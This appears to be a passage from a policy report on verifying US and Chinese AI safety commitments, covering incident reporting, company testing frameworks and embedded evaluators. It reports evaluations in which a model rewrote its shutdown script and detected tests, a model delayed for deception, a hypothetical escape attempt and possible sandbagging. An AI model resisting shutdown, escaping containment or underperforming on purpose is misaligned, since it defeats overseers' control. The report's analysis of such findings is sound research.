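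If the engineer had instead closed the connection and the model had spent nine hours trying to get out, nobody abroad would hold a trace of the incident. American developers would still want to know how the model went about it, because their own models might try the same thing. An AI notification duty would thus be partly checkable for incidents that cross borders and uncheckable for near misses inside a laboratory. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, hopes for communication about incidents that are "crossing borders or potentially crossing borders", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). A duty looks realistic for incidents that do cross borders, but communication about those that only potentially do so would have to rest on goodwill.

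### Why governments would stay quiet

In the invented case, a warning from Beijing would reveal to Washington how capable the new model is and how badly the developer contained it. If the model had used an unknown software flaw, an honest report would disclose that flaw to American intelligence while Chinese computers were still exposed to it. The warning would also have political consequences. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. A Chinese official might reasonably expect the US to use a confession in its next such accusation or to justify new sanctions.

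An American government would hesitate to send warnings too. Telling Beijing about a security weakness at a leading laboratory invites theft, and a leaked warning could lead to lawsuits against the company.

The earlier condition for deterring cheating also applies to reporting incidents, with C, the certain loss from reporting, in place of the gain from cheating. A government that weighs only its losses will report when p × L, the chance of exposure times the loss it would cause, is greater than C. Suppose outsiders would trace one incident in five, and the loss from exposure is three times the loss from an honest report. If C is 1, then p × L is 0.6 and the government keeps quiet. It would report if C were halved to 0.5, or if C stayed at 1 and better detection raised p above one in three.

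This is a reason for each side to promise not to exploit the other's reports. American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, because regulators think the information is worth more than the punishment. A similar promise between rival states could cover sanctions, prosecutions and public accusations, all of which the reporting side would see. It could not credibly cover what intelligence agencies do with the technical details. The first message should therefore give only the affected systems, the time, whether the activity has stopped, and a statement that it was unintended. According to China Daily, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another US think tank, proposes a similarly modest start, in which the two sides would begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and build from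 there.

Agreed thresholds would address another cause of silence, honest doubt about whether an event counts. Sun wants designated contacts and a shared way of classifying incidents. The international health rules of 2005 set a simple threshold. A government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours if an outbreak meets any two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it may spread abroad, or it may lead to limits on travel or trade. Criteria for AI might include whether a model acted outside its permitted environment, reached systems in another country or resisted being shut down. Officials could still lie about whether an incident met the criteria, but they could no longer claim that they hadn't been told what to report.

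Routine test messages would require the fewest resources of the proposals. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow have exchanged them every hour since the 1960s. A daily exchange on the AI line would show that it works and that somebody is on duty. It would also make contact ordinary, so a call would no longer be a political gesture. If Beijing suspended the tests in a dispute, as it might have done in 2023, Washington would at least learn of the suspension before it needed the line.

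Another of the health rules would suit the AI line. When the World Health Organization hears of a suspicious outbreak, it can ask the government concerned about it, and that government must send a first reply within 24 hours. The United States and China could make the same promise about AI. If one asked whether a particular intrusion came from a model in the other's territory, the other would have to answer within a day. This duty would be much easier to check than a duty to volunteer bad news, because the side that asked would know without satellites or inspectors if no answer came. The answer might be false, though later evidence could expose it.

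## American developers' pledges to test their models

The United States and China have not promised each other that new AI models will be tested. The existing promises come from the companies that build the models. If the dialogue turns to testing, Washington could most easily offer the testing that American developers already do, and Beijing would have to decide how much to trust it.

A developer could break an evaluation pledge by skipping a test, running one too weak to find anything, or ignoring a bad result. Outsiders often notice a skipped test because the company publishes nothing. They rarely learn of a weak test or an ignored result unless an insider tells them.

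### From Seoul to the company frameworks

Most of today's pledges derive from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, one of them Chinese, signed around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. More companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments have no legal force. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes them as an unenacted private-sector proposal in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

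Each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks became intolerable and explain what the company would do as a model approached them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or release the model at all. Companies are to assess risks before releasing a model, but before and during training only "as appropriate". They should share details that are too sensitive to publish with trusted parties such as their home governments. The US government would therefore get fuller evidence from American companies than the Chinese government, which would see only what they publish.

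Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Under each, the company names dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and defines a level of each ability that would call for stronger safeguards. It then tests whether its models have reached those levels.

The evidence available to Beijing would come mainly from system cards, which are published with a new model and describe how it did in testing. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every few months, which makes its case for how dangerous its models are as a whole. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives the length of the August report as 186 pages.

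### How well the companies have kept their word

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let their models be tested before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies on eight promises made in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A zero could mean poor security, or good security that the company did not disclose. The study therefore measured how much evidence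 companies offer, which is what a rival government would want to know, but could not establish how safely they behave.

Some disputes arise because the pledges leave key terms undefined. Google made an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public in March 2025 and published no safety document for about three weeks. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Whether it did depends on whether an "experimental" model that the public can use counts as released. Two rival governments would find such a dispute much harder to settle than a company and its critics do.

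The companies can also change their rules, and have sometimes done so shortly before the rules would have applied. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. In February 2026 it dropped an older promise to stop training if safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little while others carried on. But a change in April 2026 gave Anthropic's independent governance body a bigger role in outside reviews, according to the briefing site Signal and Syntax.

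OpenAI's April 2025 revision allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That developer could be Chinese. If the US government were offering OpenAI's pledge to China as reassurance, a Chinese company's release might therefore allow OpenAI to loosen that pledge.

OpenAI's decision to hold back a model is the best evidence that testing can change a company's plans. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised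 tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Giving up a flagship release is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to do so is stronger evidence of its seriousness than any framework could be. A skeptic in Beijing could still point out that the explanation for the decision came from OpenAI itself, and that the company could use a model without selling it.

### What the company gets to choose

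The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight and verification. The main reason is that a company can tell the truth and still leave a misleading impression, because it decides what to test, how hard to try and how to describe the result.

The effort a company puts into testing a model can greatly change the result. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing a dangerous hacking task on any one attempt. A company that lets it try once will probably record a failure. If the company allows 20 independent attempts and counts any success, the chance of recording a success rises to 64 per cent. Both results are honest, but a system card that reports the single attempt only as "did not complete the task" would hide the danger. Giving the model better tools or a few weeks of practice on similar tasks can also raise its chance of success.

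The choice of evidence also matters. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models could not yet automate its own research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the argument in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. By August, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated, as ai.rud.is noted, meaning that its models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. A saturated test can no longer show that a model is below a threshold, so the company has to rely on judgment.

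Companies can also be sincerely wrong about themselves. Anthropic's August report disclosed that the company had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's traffic for dangerous requests. Its assurances about chemical and biological misuse during those months were therefore mistaken, though sincere. The disclosure counts in the report's favour. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how much alarming material the company volunteered, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which Beijing has no particular reason to presume.

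A more basic weakness is that much of the testing happens at the end of development. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which specialises in tests for deceptive behaviour, adds that some of the worst risks may come from models that developers use internally. Such a model might copy itself somewhere it should not be or interfere with the training of its successor.

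This gap is even more serious for a rival government than for the public. Beijing is probably most worried about an unreleased model that an American laboratory is using internally to help build the next one, and a pledge that takes effect at release gives no assurance about that model.

### The evaluators now working inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff, and called this step the key to verifying any agreement to slow development. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise the same month. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) also described embedded evaluators as the most obvious way to check compliance, although Singer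 cautioned that the science of verification is young.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with such access. The post also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is the closest thing the US government has to a collective pledge it could show China. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

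The terms differ a good deal. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the arrangement at Anthropic, and *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) compares METR's access with that of the company's own risk staff. Two of OpenAI's assessors published their conditions, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

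| Team | Size or length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Tools and systems close to those of Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training records and approved staff | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
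| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected alignment tests | Nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI can request other redactions |

Google has also brought in outsiders, but for a shorter time. It joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a one-month pilot on the danger of AI agents running out of control inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot.

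Transluce states that its access at OpenAI is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

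OpenAI says in its defence that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some of its restrictions are reasonable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is normal practice for security flaws. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, just as states can refuse individual nuclear inspectors. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to excuse, because outsiders will learn only about models they could already use, while OpenAI's own board committee will receive the full findings.

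### How METR caught an understatement

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an insider can add evidence from interviews and internal data. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied the data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

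One of METR's tasks was to compare two versions of the August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

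The published sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, and a court would struggle to call it false. But it would have misled a reader trying to judge whether AI research was about to speed out of control, and nobody could have known that without the private version.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and judged from the report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in a filing to US securities regulators that it had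 met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

So an outsider read the private version, judged the public one inadequate and published that verdict under terms that let Anthropic redact it but not suppress it. Those terms are an improvement on the recent past. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined another part of the same document for METR, was subject to Anthropic's veto, although Anthropic removed nothing.

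Redactions are the weak point. In its longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered but not what had been redacted, and it acknowledged that readers would have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

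*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR does not deserve that reliance, because it has too few people and close social ties to laboratory staff, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges the ties and shares a research centre with some laboratory employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges was writing in September, and the November review weakens the suspicion that METR would be lenient with its friends. The point about authority still holds, because a company that dislikes the next review can decline to host another.

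### What three state laws add

State law makes some of these pledges harder to revoke. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. Developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This addresses part of the gap before release, but the public does not see the summaries.

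New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it similarly requires developers to publish a framework and sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

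The fines alone are too small to deter a company tempted by a large commercial gain. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that New York covers, and far less for the leading developers, so it hardly changes L, the penalty in the earlier deterrence condition. The laws do more to raise p, the chance of detection, because they protect employees, give investigators a reason to ask for documents and, from 2028 in Illinois, give auditors a right of access. They also turn a voluntary framework into a public statement that a company can get into legal trouble for ignoring.

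### Would a rival believe an American evaluator?

Americans carry out all of these checks. Beijing did not choose METR, cannot question its staff and has no way to tell whether US officials have pressured it. The redactions make this worse, because Anthropic told METR that they were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and Chinese developers are among the most obvious of these. American companies therefore most want to withhold the evidence that would best convince Beijing. Placing a Chinese evaluator at Anthropic would solve the problem of trust but create a much larger problem of espionage.

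Beijing is also suspicious of American calls for slower development, and when American executives made them in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer attribute this partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy. Singer thinks the position could change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

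The reply is that a false report would have to survive scrutiny from employees, courts, legislators and journalists who have nothing to gain from protecting it, so Beijing does not have to trust METR or any one company. Mowshowitz has already urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested. Large deceptions also need many participants. If 150 people know that a company faked its results, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of speaking out in a given year, there is about a 78 per cent chance that at least one will do so that year. Chinese officials would learn of the scandal from American newspapers on the same day as Congress.

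This argument has considerable merit, but the arithmetic depends on how many people know. With ten insiders, the chance that someone speaks out drops to less than 10 per cent. Colleagues' decisions to keep quiet are also not independent. Volkswagen sold diesel cars for years with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Engineers knew, but the fraud came to light after outside researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road. Outsiders can run similar checks on an AI model only once the public can use it, which rules out models that never leave the laboratory. The most likely failures also don't require a conspiracy. A weak test or a sentence like "not yet by a factor of 2" gives a whistleblower little to reveal.

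The reply fails if the US government is part of the deception. Courts and the press are good at exposing companies that deceive the public, but much worse at exposing classified programmes, where an employee who talks may go to prison and a judge may never see the documents. Leicht and Singer describe American AI companies as central partners in national security, despite Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon. If one of them trained a special model for the military, its public framework might not apply and embedded evaluators might never hear of the model.

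Beijing could therefore reasonably believe that American companies run the tests they describe and that their published results for released models are mostly accurate. It could believe with less confidence that an alarming result would sometimes stop a release, as in the recent case of Astra. It should infer little about the strongest internal models and nothing about secret government work. This limited confidence would be useful if the two sides wanted to raise each other's testing standards, because neither has to verify the other's tests to learn from them. It would be weak support for a promise that American models will stay below some level of capability.

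Washington could strengthen the offer a little without admitting anyone from China. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined. If every embedded team did this in a standard form, a foreign reader could at least see what the evidence does not cover. Companies could also publish the date on which each model became available to most of their staff, which METR found useful for comparing unreleased models with public ones. The companies may well refuse, because those dates would show Beijing how far their internal models were ahead of their public products.

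## Chinese developers' pledges to test their models

Chinese developers have made much the same promises as American ones but publish far less evidence of keeping them. Many of the strongest Chinese models are free to download, so American researchers can test them without asking permission, which gives Washington an advantage that Beijing lacks. Washington must take more on trust when a developer has not released its model.

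### What the companies have promised

Zhipu, a Beijing company now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments. The creators of the commitments had approached other Chinese companies, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought their absence did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

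Most of the industry instead signed a domestic version, the AI Safety Commitments. China's AI Industry Alliance released them in December 2024 with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The alliance is part of CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, so the commitments were not a purely private initiative. The summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* lists safety teams, model testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, transparency and safety research. It does not mention the most demanding part of the Seoul text, which is setting a level of danger at which a company would hold a model back.

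In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework covering dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. For each danger, it sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and if it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend work on the model or its deployment. When researchers first tested recent frontier models against these lines, none crossed a red line.

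The same month, CAICT and its partners presented a version of the industry commitments expanded to cover frontier risks and international cooperation. CAICT planned to put this version into practice through disclosure and test verification, according to Secrss, a Chinese security news site.

### DeepSeek's new release policy

The most detailed promise from a Chinese company is only days old. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, which borrows red-line categories from the Shanghai framework, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area DeepSeek compares a new model with those already available and places it in one of three tiers, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management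 Policy* sets out:

- L1: weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may release the weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
- L2: at least as strong as the best open-weight model but short of the frontier. Release requires a red-line analysis, safeguards and approval from an ethics committee.
- L3: at or beyond the frontier. DeepSeek may release the weights only if a written internal analysis shows a sufficient margin below the red lines.

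Before DeepSeek openly releases any model, it must also test the model without the filters its online service uses, because people who download the weights will not have those filters.

Washington can easily check one part of DeepSeek's pledge. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek's future model cards (its equivalent of system cards) must confirm that the company carried out the evaluation, summarise the results and give the reasons for release. If the next card omits any of this, DeepSeek will have publicly broken its promise. The safety margin for an L3 model is harder to check, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and has not committed to publishing the full analysis. Its ethics committee draws its members from the company's own departments and invites outside experts only when necessary.

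A model's tier also depends on what competitors have released. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 65 on a test of help with biological weapons and the best open-weight model scores 60, which puts the DeepSeek model in L2. If another company then releases an open-weight model that scores 70, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 even though it is no safer. DeepSeek could reasonably argue, for a single release, that withholding a model protects nobody once a more dangerous one is free to download. But if several developers followed the same rule, they could raise the level of danger step by step, with none of them responsible for much of the increase. OpenAI's clause on rival releases has a similar weakness.

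The next morning, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) raised the obvious doubt in the Chinese financial press about whether DeepSeek will follow the policy when doing so becomes expensive.

### An outside test of a DeepSeek model

DeepSeek has already paid for one outside evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). They agreed on the fee in advance. Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings. As stated, these terms give Concordia more independence than METR has at Anthropic, because Anthropic can require redactions.

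However, Concordia had much more limited access than METR. METR worked inside Anthropic, while Concordia tested the model through a programming interface (范, 2026, *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本*). Concordia published its results on 25 November, more than three months after the date in the model's name, so they probably came too late to affect the release.

In tests of whether it would resist being switched off, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40 per cent of cases without DeepSeek's filters and 12 per cent with them. When attackers kept adapting their attempts to get round its safety training, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. The filters restored between 18 and 47 points. More reassuringly, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best models in all five areas tested. It could help someone find and exploit a software flaw but could not complete a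 full attack on a real online target by itself.

The shutdown figures are hard to interpret because the model often detected that it was being tested. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or might treat the shutdown script as a puzzle to solve, so 40 per cent could be too low or too high. Washington does not have to rely on Concordia's result, though, because American researchers can download the same weights and run their own shutdown tests.

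Concordia also compares Chinese and American models on a public monitoring platform. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which summarises an earlier edition, reports consistently low risk in OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. Cyber risk in DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models spiked early and then declined. Concordia is a Chinese organisation and rated the American models as safer, so it is clearly not just promoting its own country's industry. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that by August 2026 the platform's risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

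### Counts and grades

DeepSeek's evaluation is unusual for a Chinese model. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available by launch.

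This figure covers only published tests, and SemiAnalysis acknowledged that companies could have tested in private. It also gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model and includes models from years when few developers anywhere published such tests. Without the same count for American companies, it cannot show how large the gap between the two countries is.

Chinese companies also have reasons to keep results to themselves. They give their regulator what it requires in private. Publishing a high score on a hacking or biology test could bring the same American sanctions and accusations that discourage warnings about incidents.

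The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a more direct comparison. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June:

| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
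| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The three highest-scoring companies are American, but xAI, also American, scored below two of the three Chinese companies. The grades rest largely on what companies disclose, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains, so they share some of the weakness of the SemiAnalysis count. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, which could have revealed unpublished work, but Z.ai did. DeepSeek's F also predates both the Concordia report and the new policy.

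The index does show that Zhipu appears to have broken its promise to publish a safety framework. In July 2026, the institute reported that Zhipu still had not published one, 17 months after the Seoul deadline. Zhipu may well have internal rules, and the reviewers credited it with some protection against risks from models used inside the company. But internal rules would not fulfill a promise to publish, and anyone could check whether Zhipu had published a framework by the deadline.

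### How much of Moonshot's account can outsiders check?

Moonshot, another Beijing developer, was unusually specific about a dangerous ability when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had reduced the model's capacity for cyberattacks before releasing the weights. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from training, which lowered the score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent.

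By these figures, the removal undid only about a sixth of the increase since K3. It would also do little against an attacker willing to retry, since giving the model two independent attempts at each task raises an 81 per cent chance of success to 96 per cent.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) examined the announcement two days later. At that point nobody outside Moonshot could check any of the numbers, because the company had not yet published the weights. It published them on 4 November, so outsiders can now test part of the account.

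They can check the 81 per cent figure by running the same test under the same conditions. A model with about three trillion parameters fills 1.5 to 3 terabytes, so the test needs several servers, but a government institute or a large university could run it. They can test K3 the same way. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported on outside tests that had already found K3 weak at cyberattacks.

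Outsiders cannot check the 90.5 per cent score, because it belongs to a version that Moonshot apparently never released. Without that version, they cannot confirm how large the cut was, or that there was one. The weights also do not contain a list of the training data. A lower score could come from removing hacking data, adding more of other data, or training the model to do badly on that test.

Outsiders could, however, test how lasting the cut is by training the downloaded model on hacking material and recording how much effort it takes to restore the ability. It may take little effort, because Maier thought that K3.1 Pro used the same base as K3 and differed mainly in the later stages of training. If so, whatever K3 learned about hacking early on is probably still in K3.1 Pro. This result would be more useful for American security than the 90.5 per cent figure, and Washington can obtain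 it without Moonshot's help.

### What the Chinese state tests

China has required tests for longer than any American state. Since August 2023, companies offering the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, from subversion and ethnic hatred to breaches of privacy. A company must test its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank and show that at least 90 per cent of the answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse.

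A content test shows whether a model will say something forbidden, but a test for catastrophic risk has to establish whether the model can do something dangerous, including after somebody has removed its safeguards. A model that is able to explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses to do so would pass the content test. If its developer then published the weights, a user could train away the refusal without removing the ability.

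Officials' priorities match the standard. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese authorities still focused on information security and politically sensitive content, and that the laboratories mostly treated safety as compliance. AI Safety in China pointed out that the AI article in the revised Cybersecurity Law supports better risk monitoring but creates no new binding duties for developers. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities began work in July 2026 on a safety benchmark for concerns such as data leaks and invented facts.

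State interest in catastrophic risk is growing slowly. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to AI Safety in China, but it also tested coding models and reported that most lacked adequate safeguards against cyber misuse. CAICT runs AI safety assessments and invites companies to register for them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In September 2026 the AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and biological risks. None of these steps yet requires companies to test for either risk.

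The Chinese regulator sees the compulsory assessments, but the public sees only a list of registered services. The US government can therefore learn from the list that a service passed, but not how well it did. Models that a company uses only internally don't need to be registered. The US federal process is hardly more open to the Chinese government. The Asia Society describes the evaluations begun under a June 2026 executive order as classified, voluntary and focused on cyber risks.

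### Can Beijing make the companies comply?

If the Chinese government ordered every developer to test its models for biological weapons risks, it could probably enforce the order faster than the US government could. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, China's internet regulator had its app removed from Chinese app stores. A year later it fined Didi about $1.2 billion for violating data laws. US state laws on frontier AI allow fines of at most $3 million. A promise from Beijing about what its developers will do might therefore be more dependable than the developers' own pledges, as long as Beijing wanted it kept.

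Foreigners would have difficulty finding out when a Chinese developer hasn't kept its pledge to test its models. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and lack the independence to expose a failure the leadership would prefer to hide. Local officials often profit from a successful company and may protect it, even from the central government. In the 2010s, for example, some local governments under-reported industrial pollution until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Journalists who discover such failures may not be free to report them.

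The 2008 contaminated milk scandal shows both the strength and the secrecy of this system. The dairy company Sanlu had received complaints about its infant formula for months before the public heard that it contained melamine, an industrial chemical. Local officials did not want a public recall in the weeks around the Beijing Olympics. Fonterra, a New Zealand company that owned 43 per cent of Sanlu, told its government, which alerted Beijing. The central authorities then acted quickly, and courts sentenced Sanlu's chairwoman to life in prison and two other people to death. By then about 300,000 children had fallen ill and six had died.

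Foreigners learned of the problem early because a foreign company had inside access. No foreign company seems to have comparable access to a leading Chinese AI developer. Secrecy laws would also make an employee more hesitant to talk to an American reporter. In the earlier example of 150 insiders, if this risk reduced each person's yearly chance of speaking out to 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one would speak out in a given year would be about 14 per cent instead of 78 per cent.

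### The two countries' evidence compared

| | American developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The leaders publish safety frameworks and detailed system cards | Results for few models so far; DeepSeek promises a summary with each future release |
| Outside evaluators | Teams with inside access at Anthropic and OpenAI, subject to redactions | Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model through an interface, without a company veto |
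| Legal penalties | Small fines, but for breaking rules about catastrophic risk | Severe powers, but the binding tests mostly concern content |
| Whistleblowers | California protects employees who report serious dangers | Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published policy in mid-2026; an expert draft law would add protection |
| Open weights | The strongest models are closed | Many of the strongest models can be downloaded |

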